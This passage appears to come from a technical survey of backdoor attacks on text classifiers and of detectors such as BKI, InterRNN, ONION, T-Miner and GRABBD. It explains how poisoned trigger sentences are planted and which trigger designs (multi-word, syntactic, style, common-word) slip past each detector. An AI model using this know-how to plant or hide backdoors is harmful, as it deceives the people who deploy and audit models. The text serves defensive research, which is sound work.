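Neural Cleanse, DeepInspect and most of the query-only detectors look for changes to an image. Many text classifiers in 2019 were recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which read a text one word at a time, and image methods are hard to apply to them. An early defence for these networks, Backdoor Keyword Identification (BKI), looks for trigger words in the training data instead of reconstructing a trigger from the model.

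### How a recurrent network reads a sentence

An RNN first turns each word into a list of numbers, called a word vector. It also keeps a second list, the hidden state, as a memory of what it has read so far. At each word, it computes a new hidden state h from the word vector x and the previous hidden state:

hₜ = tanh(W · xₜ + U · hₜ₋₁ + b)

The weights W, U and b are the same for every word, and tanh maps each value into the range from −1 to 1. After the last word, one or two more layers turn the final hidden state into confidence scores. For the text "a lifeless film", the network computes three hidden states. Only the third reaches those layers, so it must contain any information about "lifeless" that the scores depend on.

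Simple RNNs are bad at learning to remember things over long texts, because the gradients tend to shrink towards zero or grow out of control as training works backwards through many words. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) reduces this problem by adding a cell state c, which can carry information along with little change:

cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · tanh(W · xₜ + U · hₜ₋₁ + b)

hₜ = oₜ · tanh(cₜ)

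The network computes the forget gate f, the input gate i and the output gate o from the current word and the previous hidden state. Their values lie between 0 and 1 and set how much of the old cell state to keep, how much new information to add and how much of the result to pass to the hidden state. After 50 words, about 61% of a stored value remains if the forget gate stays at 0.99, but only 0.5% if it stays at 0.9. An LSTM can therefore retain information about a trigger in the middle of a long review until the end.

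### Why image detectors do not carry over

In *Text backdoor detection using an interpretable RNN abstract model*, Fan and Si (2021) introduce the detector InterRNN and give two reasons why image methods are hard to apply to RNNs.

Neural Cleanse's search for triggers in images is hard to apply to text, partly because text is discrete. In an image, it can make a pixel slightly brighter, check whether the target class's score rises, and continue in the same direction. With text, the gradient with respect to a word vector exists, but a small step along it usually leads to a vector that belongs to no word. *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification*, the paper that introduced BKI, overstates this problem by claiming that nobody can calculate an input gradient for text.

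A defender could still try every word in a 20,000-word vocabulary as a one-word trigger, but there are 3.2 × 10²¹ possible five-word sequences.

The other reason is that a hidden unit in an RNN doesn't correspond to a fixed part of the input. In an image classifier, a trigger in the bottom right corner always reaches the network through the same pixels, so a defender can look for neurons that respond to it. An RNN's hidden state, however, depends on all the words read so far. The same unit might have a high activation after the third word because of a negation, and after the fortieth because of a trigger. Fan and Si conclude that matching an inserted pattern to particular activations is impossible.

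Many text classifiers also have only two classes, too few for the outlier tests in Neural Cleanse and DeepInspect to flag either one.

### A trigger sentence in film reviews

BKI had to stop the attack by Dai and Chen, who trained an LSTM on 10,000 film reviews from IMDB, half positive and half negative. They poisoned the data by inserting a trigger sentence at a random place in some negative reviews, even in the middle of another sentence, and changing the label to positive. The model therefore learned to respond to the sentence anywhere in a review, so a detector cannot rely on its position. The attacker needs only a small part of the training data and no knowledge of the network. The table shows how often the trigger made the model classify negative reviews as positive, averaged over five runs.

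| Poisoned reviews | 5-word trigger | 10-word trigger | 15-word trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.5%) | 57.5% | 72.6% | 78.4% |
| 100 (1%) | 82.0% | 90.3% | 95.5% |
| 200 (2%) | 96.8% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| 500 (5%) | 98.6% | 99.7% | 99.4% |

Dai and Chen's main result, a success rate of around 95% with 1% poisoning, applies only to the longest trigger. Accuracy on clean reviews stayed within about one percentage point of the clean model's 84.5%. Since the clean model already misclassifies roughly 15% of reviews, a few of the attack's successes were probably not caused by the trigger.

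### Scoring each word

The same two researchers developed BKI as a defence against their own attack. It assumes the defender has the trained model and its training set, but no data known to be clean and no knowledge of the trigger or the target class. Because the trigger already occurs in the poisoned examples, BKI doesn't have to generate one. It measures how strongly each word affects the LSTM's hidden states, so it doesn't need to assign a fixed meaning to any hidden unit.

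The first score measures how much the hidden state changes when the network reads the word wᵢ:

S₁(wᵢ) = ‖hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁‖∞

The symbol ‖·‖∞ stands for the largest absolute change in any single value. If a hidden state goes from (0.1, −0.3, 0.5) to (0.2, 0.5, 0.4), the absolute changes are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, so S₁ is 0.8.

A word can change the state sharply and still have little effect on the result, if the network soon forgets it. The second score therefore compares the final hidden state for the full text with the final state after deleting the word:

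S₂(wᵢ) = ‖h_last − h′_last‖∞

The word's importance is S₁ + S₂. Computing S₂ means running the network again with each word deleted in turn. An IMDB review has 231 words on average, so a training set of 25,000 reviews takes about 5.8 million runs.

BKI keeps the five most important words of each example as its keywords. When the trigger was "time flies like an arrow", "flies" and "arrow" had high scores, while the other three words scored about as low as normal words. Either "flies" or "arrow" could score highest, so keeping only the top word would have missed one of them in some examples.

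### Pooling the scores and removing examples

BKI then pools the keywords from the whole training set. For each keyword and label, it records N, the number of examples in which the keyword appears, and S̄, its average importance. It keeps the labels separate because all the poisoned examples have the target label, while the same word may also occur in clean examples from other classes.

A trigger word should have a high average importance and appear in a fair number of examples. BKI ranks the keywords by

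g = S̄ · log₁₀ N · log₁₀((αn)² / N),

where n is the size of the training set and α is a setting, 0.1 in the experiments. The two logarithms together are largest when N is αn, or 10% of the training set. The table applies the formula to three invented keywords in a training set of 25,000 texts.

| Keyword | Examples (N) | Average importance | Product of the logarithms | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger word | 500 | 1.0 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
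| Common word | 5,000 | 0.5 | 11.5 | 5.7 |
| Rare word | 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

The rare word has the highest average importance but drops to last place because it appears in only two examples. The ranking of words that appear in hundreds or thousands of examples depends almost entirely on their importance to the network, because the logarithms make little difference. Even a keyword in all 25,000 examples would have a product of 10.5, close to the maximum of 11.5.

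BKI treats the keyword with the highest g as part of a trigger and removes every example whose five keywords include it. The defender then trains a new model on the remaining data.

### Results on four datasets

The researchers tested BKI with six trigger sentences on each of four datasets: IMDB, DBpedia descriptions in 14 classes, posts from 20 newsgroups, and Reuters news reports in five classes. They poisoned 2% to 4% of the data, enough for an attack success rate of at least 90%. The ranges in the table cover the six triggers, and the last column shows BKI's results on the unpoisoned data.

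| Dataset | Poisoned examples removed | Attack success before | Attack success after retraining | Examples removed from unpoisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 98–100% | 98–99.8% | 10–15% | 0.92% (230) |
| DBpedia | 97.5–100% | 97–100% | 0–2% | 6.91% (967) |
| 20 newsgroups | 92–99.8% | 93–97% | 1–2.5% | 2.48% (373) |
| Reuters | 95–100% | 97.5–99.9% | 0.3–12% | 1.96% (128) |

In all 24 poisoned datasets, the word BKI picked came from the real trigger. The 10–15% success rate left on IMDB after retraining is weak evidence of a surviving backdoor, because the retrained models also misclassify about 13% of clean reviews. On Reuters, part of one backdoor may have survived. The trigger "bind the sack before it be full" still sent 11.7% of texts to its target class after retraining, compared with 3.3% for another trigger with the same target. BKI had missed about nine of the 260 or so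 examples poisoned with the first trigger.

BKI removed few clean examples from the poisoned datasets. The reported precision implies at most 53 on IMDB, where the trigger word was "late", and no more than about three on any other dataset. "Late" is also an important word in some clean reviews, and BKI removes those along with the poisoned ones.

It made more mistakes on some of the unpoisoned data. For example, it removed 967 clean examples from the original DBpedia dataset, more than three times the roughly 280 it removed from each poisoned version. The number of removed examples is therefore a poor indicator of whether a dataset was poisoned.

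Removing these examples lowered accuracy by about one percentage point or less on three of the datasets and by three points, from 81.6% to 78.6%, on 20 newsgroups. The larger drop may be partly chance, since the accuracy of the poisoned newsgroup models varied by about as much before cleaning.

The researchers also tried treating pairs of neighbouring words as single keywords. This reduced the clean examples removed from DBpedia to 3.35% and from 20 newsgroups to 0.60%, but BKI also missed more poisoned examples. In the worst case, it removed only 83% of the poisoned examples. With another trigger, on DBpedia, it missed about 24 of 280, and the attack still worked 14.3% of the time after retraining.

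### Cleaning a dataset is not judging a model

DeepInspect checks a finished model for backdoors, while BKI identifies training examples to remove, so someone who has downloaded a model without its training data cannot use BKI.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, distinguish between attackers who release a dataset, a general pre-trained model, or a model already trained for a particular task. They write that defences that filter the training data, such as BKI, suit only the first case.

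Even with the training data, BKI doesn't determine whether a model has a backdoor. Some keyword always has the highest g, and the method sets no minimum below which the defender should conclude that the data are clean. It therefore has no false-positive rate for models to compare with DeepInspect's. The nearest equivalent is the share of clean examples it removes. A defender who inspects the chosen word could still miss a backdoor, because "includes" and "caught", two of the trigger words BKI found, would look harmless in most lists.

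Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020) could find only one existing defence against text backdoors, BKI, which they considered useless once someone else had trained the model. So they designed *ONION* to check inputs instead. It uses GPT-2, a language model, to compute a text's perplexity, which is high when the words are hard to predict. ONION measures the perplexity with each word left out in turn, then removes the words whose absence lowers it by more than a set threshold.

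A rare string like "cf" stands out in this test, but the words in a trigger sentence stand out less because each is partly predictable from the others. On LSTM classifiers of film-review sentences, ONION cut the success rate of rare-word triggers from 94% to 48%, and that of a trigger sentence from 99.5% to only 77%. In an experiment with BERT, ONION removed at least one word from 29% of clean sentences, although overall accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

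### Triggers without a keyword

BKI assumes the attacker planted a single backdoor. If the attacker spread the poisoned examples over ten unrelated trigger sentences, one run would find a word from one sentence and leave most of the other triggers in place. The defender could repeat the procedure, but without a minimum for g it is unclear when to stop, and each extra round may remove more clean examples.

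BKI also needs the trigger words to appear in the poisoned examples. The attack with the James Bond film title left the title out of its poisoned examples, so BKI would have no trigger word to find.

*Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) reports that BKI and ONION both fail against stealthier attacks, and attributes this to the fluency of the poisoned sentences. Fluency may explain ONION's failure, but probably not BKI's, since "time flies like an arrow" is also fluent and BKI found it every time. A more likely reason is that some of these attacks have no fixed trigger words. Cui and colleagues describe backdoors triggered by a particular sentence structure or writing style. An attacker can rewrite each poisoned example in that structure or style using different words, so the examples need not share a keyword.

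## InterRNN and the reduction of a recurrent network to an automaton, 2021

BKI scores each word by how far it moves an RNN's hidden state. InterRNN, Fan and Si's detector, instead uses the hidden states to turn the network into a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states. It then uses the automaton to explain how each word affects the result. A trigger word should stand out because it sends the network to the target class almost regardless of the rest of the text.

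### Finite automata

A finite automaton reads a sequence one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Its definition has five parts: an alphabet X of symbols, a set Q of states, one or more starting states, a set of accepting states and a transition function δ. In a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), the current state and the next symbol fix the next state:

δ: Q × X → Q

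For example, a DFA with four states can check that a string of 0s and 1s never has three 0s in a row. Three of the states stand for strings that so far end in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s, and the fourth means that three 0s in a row have already appeared. A 1 returns the automaton to the first state unless it has reached the fourth. The first three states are accepting, which means the automaton accepts a string if it finishes in one of them.

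Like an automaton, an RNN reads one symbol at a time and keeps a state, but its hidden state may be 512 numbers, so the possible states are practically endless. The defender builds an automaton by grouping similar hidden states and treating each group as one abstract state.

Grouping makes some transitions ambiguous. Suppose the hidden states after "not" and after "very" fall into the same group. The word "good" then leads to a negative state in one case and a positive state in the other. A nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA) allows for this by returning a set of possible next states:

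δ: Q × X → P(Q),

where P(Q) is the collection of all subsets of Q. A probabilistic automaton also records how likely each next state is. If "good" led to the positive state in 70 of 100 cases, the NFA would list both states, and the probabilistic automaton would give them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A DFA that kept only the more frequent transition would treat "not good" as praise.

### From hidden states to abstract states

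InterRNN builds an NFA. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, had already published a way to extract a probabilistic automaton. (They are not the group behind B3D.) Their method has six steps:

1. Run the training texts through the RNN and record the hidden state after every word.
2. Sort the hidden states into K groups with K-means, an algorithm that looks for K centres that lie as close as possible to the points around them.
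3. Replace each hidden state with the symbol of its group. This turns every text into a short string, the abstract trace, which ends with the text's label.
4. Arrange the traces in a tree, and count how many texts pass through each branching point, or node.
5. Merge nodes that behave alike. The remaining nodes are the automaton's states, and the counts give the transition probabilities.
6. Compare the automaton's labels with the RNN's. If they disagree too often, add another group and start again.

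One example in the paper is a review that calls a film "a fine little amuse-bouche". The review has nine words after its most common words are removed. With K = 2, its trace is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, followed by P for positive. The network changes groups at the fourth word, "fine", and stays in the new group until the end.

Dong and colleagues illustrate the tree with 100 traces made of the symbols a and b. Of these, 80 begin with a. The next symbol is a in 50 of those 80 and b in the other 30, so the two transitions from the node for a have probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375.

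Two nodes can merge if they end in the same symbol and every possible continuation is about equally likely from both. If F(n) and F(n′) are the numbers of texts that pass through the nodes, the difference in probability must be smaller than

√(6ε · log F(n) / F(n)) + √(6ε · log F(n′) / F(n′)).

The bound is looser for nodes with few texts, because their probabilities are less certain. With the published setting of ε = 64, the bound for two nodes with 1,000 texts each is about 3.3, although two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. Such nodes therefore merge automatically if they end in the same symbol, and so does any node that only 200 poisoned texts pass through.

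### How closely the automaton follows the network

Dong and colleagues measure fidelity, the share of test texts to which the automaton and the RNN give the same label. They tested LSTMs and GRUs (a slightly simpler relative of the LSTM) on film-review sentences and on IMDB reviews of up to 50 words. They searched for the right number of groups with a target fidelity of 99% and a time limit of 400 seconds.

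| Network | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of the automaton | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, review sentences | 77.5% | 76.0% | 93.5% |
| GRU, review sentences | 77.3% | 76.3% | 92.0% |
| LSTM, short IMDB reviews | 84.4% | 82.6% | 95.3% |
| GRU, short IMDB reviews | 84.2% | 79.6% | 85.5% |

In a separate comparison, an earlier method that builds a deterministic finite automaton from the most frequent transitions had a fidelity of 64% on the review sentences and 62% on IMDB, where guessing would score about 50%. The probabilistic automata reached 89% and 96%. Discarding the less frequent transitions therefore seems to lose much of the network's behavior.

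The high fidelity is limited evidence that the automaton captures how the RNN processes a review, because the automaton's input comes from the RNN's own hidden states. To classify a review, the defender runs it through the RNN, converts the hidden states into a trace and follows that trace through the automaton. The last hidden state already determines the RNN's label, so if the groups of hidden states roughly separate positive from negative final states, the automaton will usually agree with the RNN, even if its transitions describe the earlier steps badly.

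The transitions are also labeled with group symbols instead of words, so the automaton cannot show directly what "fine" does in each state. Another earlier method builds a DFA with words as its alphabet. It had slightly higher fidelity on artificial languages with two to 28 symbols, but timed out on the review sentences, whose vocabulary has 20,995 words.

### Adversarial text and triggered text

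Dong and colleagues used their automata to detect adversarial texts, which an attacker alters just enough to change the label. Such a text usually ends near the border between two classes, so the automaton should be unsure about it. They measure this with a ratio:

T = probability of the RNN's label / probability of all other labels

The review with the "amuse-bouche" ends in a state from which the automaton reaches the positive label with probability 0.846 and the negative label with probability 0.154. Its T, the ratio of the two, is therefore 5.5. Texts with a T below some threshold count as adversarial.

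They tested this on 1,000 normal texts and 1,000 altered versions per dataset. The table shows how the number of groups affected the size of the GRU automata and their AUROC on this task.

| Groups | States, review sentences | AUROC | States, IMDB | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.68 | 5 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 11 | 0.78 | 46 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 18 | 0.82 | 46 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 12 | 0.84 | 567 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 48 | 0.85 | 1,505 | 0.92 |

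A person can check a diagram with five states but can hardly check one with 1,505. On IMDB, an automaton built with six groups detected adversarial texts about as well as one built with ten, and it had far fewer states.

The same ratio would probably not detect backdoors. Training on poisoned data teaches the network to assign triggered texts to the target class with high confidence, as in the review that "cf" turned 100% positive. A triggered text should therefore have a high T and look even safer than an ordinary one. To find a trigger, the defender needs to know which word influenced the network and whether it should have so much influence.

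### A three-state example

Xie, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *RNNRepair*, keep the words in the trace, so it alternates between states and words: q₀, x₁, q₁, x₂, q₂ and so on. A defender can use such traces to list the states that each word leads to from each starting state. Two of the researchers also worked on InterRNN.

The table below shows this for an invented film-review classifier with a backdoor. The classifier's abstract states are Undecided, Negative and Positive, and every text begins in Undecided.

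| Word | From Undecided | From Negative | From Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| film | Undecided | Negative | Positive |
| dull | Negative | Negative | Undecided or Negative |
| fine | Positive | Negative or Undecided | Positive |
| cf | Positive | Positive | Positive |

The text "dull film" takes the network from Undecided to Negative, where it stays. In "dull fine film", the word "fine" may bring it back to Undecided, but not to Positive. In "dull cf film", the word "cf" takes it directly from Negative to Positive, and "film" leaves it there. The path shows which word changed the result, and the table shows that "cf" leads to Positive from every state.

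A path like this explains one decision. According to the abstract of Fan and Si's paper, InterRNN uses its NFA to produce such explanations, then finds trigger words by comparing the network's behaviour on triggered and normal sentences.

### InterRNN's test for a trigger word

*A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (Sheng, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes InterRNN's scoring in more detail. For each word in a sentence, InterRNN calculates the word's importance, based on its position and the abstract model, and two influence scores, called existence influence and deletion influence. The survey doesn't define these two scores, but their names suggest that the first measures the effect of having the word in the sentence and the second the effect of removing it.

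The final decision comes from an insertion test. InterRNN inserts the suspected word w into a set of clean sentences and measures the average change in the predicted probability, Δ(w). It does the same with similar words and treats w as a trigger if

Δ(w) − average Δ(similar words) > threshold.

Comparing a word with similar words is necessary because a clean network can react strongly to a word for good reasons. In the three-state example, "masterpiece" might also lead to Positive from every state, and the automaton alone would not be enough to distinguish it from "cf". But "triumph" would probably have a similar effect to "masterpiece", while other meaningless strings would have almost none. The following numbers are invented.

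| Inserted word | Δ of the word | Average Δ of similar words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| cf, the trigger | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| masterpiece | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| lulz, not a trigger | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| arrow, one word of a five-word trigger | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.27 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the test detects "cf" without flagging "masterpiece". But to catch "arrow", the defender has to lower the threshold below 0.27, and the test then wrongly flags "lulz" too.

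The word "lulz" comes from a real error that Xie and colleagues describe, which involved no planted trigger. An RNN classified "Just noticed who gave that lulz" as positive until it read the last word, then switched to negative. In the training data, the network had read "that" 89 times in the same state, but it had never read "lulz" in the state that followed. In another case without a planted trigger, "heck" made a network misclassify the harmless question "Who the heck is Ramona anyway".

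The effect of a rare word can depend on very few training examples. When a rare word caused an error, Xie and colleagues inserted it into positive training sentences and retrained the network. Five sentences per error were enough to correct half of the errors on a dataset of toxic comments. A clean network may therefore give quite a few rare words accidental effects that words of similar meaning don't share.

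These accidents matter more when the defender tests many words. If one ordinary word in 10,000 exceeded the threshold, and the words were independent, a clean model with a vocabulary of 20,000 words would have about an 86% chance of at least one false alarm. Detectors that reconstruct triggers for text classifiers have a similar problem with ordinary words.

### Does InterRNN need poisoned sentences?

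The insertion test needs only clean sentences and a list of suspected words. Sheng and colleagues don't explain where the suspected words come from, but the abstract describes a comparison with "backdoor sentences", which suggests that the defender has some triggered texts. If the words come from those texts, InterRNN has the same limitation as BKI, and someone who has only downloaded a model cannot use it.

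A defender without triggered texts could still run the insertion test on the whole vocabulary. With 20,000 words and 100 clean sentences, this takes two million runs of the RNN, about a third of what BKI needs for 25,000 IMDB reviews. The automaton would then mainly help explain the flagged words.

According to the abstract, InterRNN detected backdoors effectively on four benchmark datasets and explained decisions better than existing methods. These claims are hard to weigh because the abstract gives no detection or false-positive rates. Sheng and colleagues list InterRNN as a defence for LSTMs and GRUs against triggers made of whole sentences. BKI handles the same kind of attack, but they list it only for LSTMs. InterRNN needs the model's hidden states, so it cannot check a model through a web service that returns only scores or labels.

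### What the abstraction can hide

The three-state example leaves out the memory of the trigger that a real backdoor would need. In the text "cf dull film", "cf" takes the automaton from Undecided to Positive, and then "dull" takes it to Undecided or Negative. But Dai and Chen trained their network with the trigger at random positions, so it learned to return the target class even when negative words followed. The automaton can't do this because it treats "positive because of the trigger" and "positive because of praise" as the same state.

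A fourth state would solve this. The word "cf" would move the network to that state from any other, and every later word would keep it there. Whether a clustering algorithm finds such a state depends on the data. If 200 of 10,000 reviews contain a trigger and each has 100 words after the trigger, only 20,000 of about 2.3 million hidden states reflect that the trigger has appeared. K-means is designed to reduce the total distance over all the points, and splitting a large group of ordinary states may reduce it more than giving these 20,000 their own group. If the defender has only clean texts, there are no such hidden states to group.

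RNNRepair instead adds groups until the RNN would give the same label to most of the hidden states in each one. This produces clear positive and negative groups, but it does not require separating triggered states from ordinary positive ones, because the RNN gives both the same label.

Xie and colleagues also measured how much of the network's behaviour their groups preserve. They trained a simple classifier on the sequence of groups that each toxic or harmless comment passes through.

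| Information given to the simple classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number of each group | 63.0% |
| Share of each group's hidden states with each label | 88.9% |
| Both, plus the RNN's label after each word | 89.0% |
| (The original RNN) | 92.1% |

The first two rows describe the same groups. Xie and colleagues note that each group number corresponds to one set of shares, so the classifier probably did badly with the numbers because they are arbitrary labels. With the shares, its accuracy was about three percentage points lower than the RNN's. That is a small loss in overall accuracy, but a backdoor affects so few normal texts that its effect could lie entirely within those three points.

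### Triggers that no single word can reveal

InterRNN's insertion test works best when one word is enough to activate the backdoor. Sheng and colleagues describe an attack in which the trigger works only if several words all appear in the text. The attacker also adds training examples that contain some of the trigger words but keep their correct labels, so the network learns to ignore incomplete triggers. If the attack works as intended, inserting the words one at a time changes almost nothing. The words can also be ordinary, as in the example Wei, Fan and colleagues (2023) give in *BDMMT* of a review that mentions watching a film with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend.

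The automaton also has trouble with such triggers. Suppose the attacker uses "friends" and "cinema" together as the trigger. After "friends", the hidden state has to record that half of the trigger has been read, but it may otherwise look much the same as before. If both states fall into the same group, "cinema" leads sometimes to Positive and sometimes to Negative. An NFA records both possibilities without showing that the earlier word made the difference.

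Triggers made of syntax or style need no fixed words, so they are as hard for InterRNN's insertion test to detect as they are for BKI. In the syntactic attack that Sheng and colleagues describe, the attacker picks a sentence structure that is rare in normal texts. For a style trigger, the attacker rewrites sample texts in several styles, trains a classifier to tell the rewritten texts from the originals, and chooses the style that is easiest to recognise. *CLIBE* (2024), which presents a later detector for language models, calls backdoors with such variable triggers "dynamic".

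Wei and colleagues show what this does to a sentence that called a film "a valueless kiddie paean to pro basketball underwritten by the nba". In the style of Shakespeare, it becomes "a useless paean to the nba". The versions in the style of song lyrics and of tweets are identical, so no one could tell from this sentence alone which of the two styles the attacker had chosen. Both versions contain the word "useless", but inserting it into a clean review wouldn't set off either backdoor.

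Results for these attacks also need careful interpretation. The biblical version of the same sentence, "a paean to the pro basketball league", loses the criticism. A clean classifier might well label it positive, and the attacker would count that as a success. Sheng and colleagues cite experiments in which text attacks succeeded about 20% of the time even without poisoned training data.

An automaton might still help detect triggers based on syntax or style if the defender looked at the states instead of the words. Texts with the same rare structure could pass through the same unusual sequence of states even if they had no words in common. But the grouping of hidden states into automaton states would have to preserve that sequence, and the defender would need triggered texts to find it.

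BDMMT, which Fan also worked on, checks individual inputs for triggers and doesn't use an automaton. The defender plants their own backdoor in the suspect model, makes many copies of the model with small random changes, and measures how much each text's predicted probability varies between copies. This probability tends to vary less for texts with triggers than for clean ones, and the defender uses their own triggers to train a classifier to recognise the difference. On a dataset of news articles, BDMMT detected at least 92% of texts with character, word or sentence triggers, but only about 76% of those with a style trigger.

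## Reconstructing triggers in text classifiers, 2021 to 2025

Someone who has only a downloaded text classifier cannot use BKI, and probably cannot use InterRNN either. Four detectors published between 2021 and 2025 need only the model and at most a few dozen clean texts per class. They search for words that make the model assign other texts to a suspected class.

As with images, this search succeeds even on clean models. In text, it tends to find ordinary words strongly linked to a class, such as "delicious" in restaurant reviews. These words cause most false positives in this line of work.

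### How T-Miner generates candidate phrases

*T-Miner* (Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues, 2021) trains a second network to edit texts until the suspect classifier changes its label. This network is a sequence-to-sequence model, which takes one text and generates another. Like DeepInspect's auto-encoder, it has an encoder and a decoder, but its decoder also takes the desired class as input and generates the new text word by word.

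The defender needs no real texts for this. T-Miner draws words at random from the classifier's vocabulary to make nonsense texts of 15 words. The generator first practises on 100,000 of them without the classifier. It then trains on 5,000 that the classifier has labelled, and minimises

L = L_R + 0.5 · L_C + 0.03 · L_div.

The reconstruction loss L_R grows as the new text differs more from the original, which keeps the edits small. The classification loss L_C is the cross-entropy of the classifier's output for the desired class. The diversity loss L_div measures how much the edits vary within a batch of texts. A trigger works on every text, but without this loss the generator could find a different edit for each one. When Azizi and colleagues removed it, T-Miner missed 16 of 50 backdoored models.

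The classifier normally takes whole words as input, which would block the gradients. During training, the decoder therefore passes on its probabilities for every word in the vocabulary instead of picking a single word. The classifier takes the resulting blend as input, and a small change in the probabilities produces a small change in its scores.

After training, T-Miner tests the generator's edits in four steps:

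1. It feeds 1,000 nonsense texts from the source class to the generator and collects the words that the generator adds. In one text, the generator replaced "bernard" with "nail" and "whisky" with "suspense", so the candidate was "nail suspense". One of the triggers in the experiments was "nail biting suspense".
2. It makes variants of each candidate by replacing one word at a time with the five words the decoder rated most likely at that point.
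3. It inserts each candidate into 200 nonsense texts and keeps those that move at least 60% of the texts into the target class.
4. It compares the remaining candidates with 1,000 random phrases that the classifier also assigns to the target class. For each phrase, it records the activations in the last hidden layer and compresses them to fewer dimensions. DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, then groups points that have enough close neighbours and marks the rest as outliers. If any candidate is an outlier, T-Miner flags the model.

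The last step relies on the empirical observation that planted triggers tended to produce unusual activations, while the activations of other phrases that flip the label usually clustered together. Because this test compares phrases within one class, it works on classifiers with only two classes, where the outlier test in Neural Cleanse cannot flag anything.

### T-Miner's errors

Azizi and colleagues built 240 clean and 240 backdoored models for their main test, using triggers of one to four words and poisoning 10% of the training data. The last row shows their separate test on spam filters.

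| Task | Architecture | Clean models flagged | Backdoored models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp restaurant reviews | LSTM | 3 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Hate speech in tweets | LSTM | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Film reviews | LSTM | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| AG News topics | Two-way LSTM | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Fakeddit fake news | Transformer | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Enron spam | Two-way LSTM | 16 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

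In the main test, T-Miner had a false-positive rate of 1.25% and no false negatives. All three false positives came from restaurant reviews, where T-Miner flagged phrases such as "delicious gem phenomenal" and "delicious wonderful perfect". The word "delicious" appeared in 20% of the positive training reviews. A trigger planted at a poisoning rate of 10% is roughly as common among the positive examples, so "delicious" was about as useful to the classifier as a trigger would be. Azizi and colleagues call such words inherent triggers of the dataset.

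T-Miner does much worse on spam classifiers, where it wrongly flags 40% of clean models. Earlier work had found that even random changes to the input cause many errors in classifiers trained on these emails. Azizi and colleagues therefore describe the false positives as a useful side effect, because they reveal that the models are fragile. But with so many false positives, a defender would learn little from T-Miner about whether somebody had tampered with a flagged spam filter.

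Class-associated words can also hide a backdoor. Without the variants in step 2, T-Miner missed 25 of the 240 backdoored models. Nineteen of these were news classifiers whose trigger made them label world news as sports. The generator proposed "nba", "nascar" and "stadium" instead of the trigger words, and the proposed words were too weak to pass the 60% filter.

In other models, such words helped. T-Miner recovered only "stuffed" from the trigger "white stuffed meatballs", but the phrase "goto stuffed wonderful" changed the model's classification of 98% of the nonsense texts and was an outlier. T-Miner recovered at least one trigger word in all 240 backdoored models, but never all four words of a four-word trigger.

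An attacker can make detection harder by building the trigger from very common words. This attack required poisoning 25% of the data, and T-Miner missed 25 of the 150 models backdoored this way. In 63 of the 125 it caught, the flagged phrases contained no trigger word, so blocking those phrases would not have stopped the attack.

### Following the gradient to a word

Guo, Wang and Cohn (2022), in *Detecting Backdoors in Deep Text Classifiers*, search for triggers directly, without a generator. (They are not the group behind AEVA.) Their detector, GRABBD, needs the model's weights and 50 clean texts per class. It puts a random word in front of these texts and computes the gradient ∇L of the loss for the suspected class with respect to that word's vector. The effect of swapping in another word is then approximately

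change in loss ≈ (e_new − e_old) · ∇L,

where e_old and e_new are the two word vectors. One matrix multiplication gives this estimate for the entire vocabulary. GRABBD tries the most promising words on the clean texts, keeps the best, and restarts many times with the words it has already tried removed.

It searches only for triggers of one or two words, even though real ones may be longer. Searching for longer triggers would cause false positives, because adding several negative words to a short positive sentence makes the sentence negative, and a classifier with no backdoor would correctly change its label.

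GRABBD judges a model by the ten most successful triggers for each class. It takes the difference between the median success rate for the suspected class and the median for the others, adds the highest success rate, and flags the model if the sum exceeds 1. This works if a backdoor makes one class much easier to reach than the rest, but some clean models have the same imbalance. In clean models trained on OffensEval, a set of tweets labelled as offensive or not, adding two offensive words to a harmless tweet almost always made the model label it offensive. The best triggers for making it label offensive tweets harmless worked only 40% of the time, so the sum is about 1.6, well above the cutoff.

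Guo and colleagues advise users to read the top ten triggers and judge whether they are reasonable. This is easy with a list of insults but harder with a word like "additionally", which the researchers used as a trigger.

GRABBD's reported precision is 94.6% and its reported recall is 98.1% on 53 backdoored and 11 clean models. This means it detected 52 of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged three of the clean ones, a false-positive rate of 27%. The precision is high mainly because most of the test models had a backdoor. With equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, the same error rates would give a precision of about 78%.

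Whole-sentence triggers were much harder to find. GRABBD detected only three of nine models that had them, and in one of the three it found the phrase "unwatchable unwatchable". This shares no words with the real trigger, "I watched this movie last weekend", so an ordinary negative word may have caused the detection.

### Triggers that read naturally

A search for the strongest words may overlook triggers that attackers have chosen to fit the surrounding text. Xie, He and colleagues (2025), who are not the group behind RNNRepair, address this problem in *Semantic and Precise Trigger Inversion* with a detector called SemInv. SemInv needs the model's gradients and 20 clean texts, and it searches for triggers of five tokens (words or word fragments).

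SemInv keeps a score θ for every possible token at each of the five positions, and turns the scores into probabilities with the Gumbel-softmax formula:

π = softmax((θ + random noise) / T)

At a low temperature T, nearly all the probability falls on a single token, so each draw resembles a real word choice. The formula is still smooth, which lets gradient descent adjust the scores. The search minimises

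ℓ_re + λ · (|ℓ_sem(x) − ℓ_sem(x′)| + ℓ_sem(t)).

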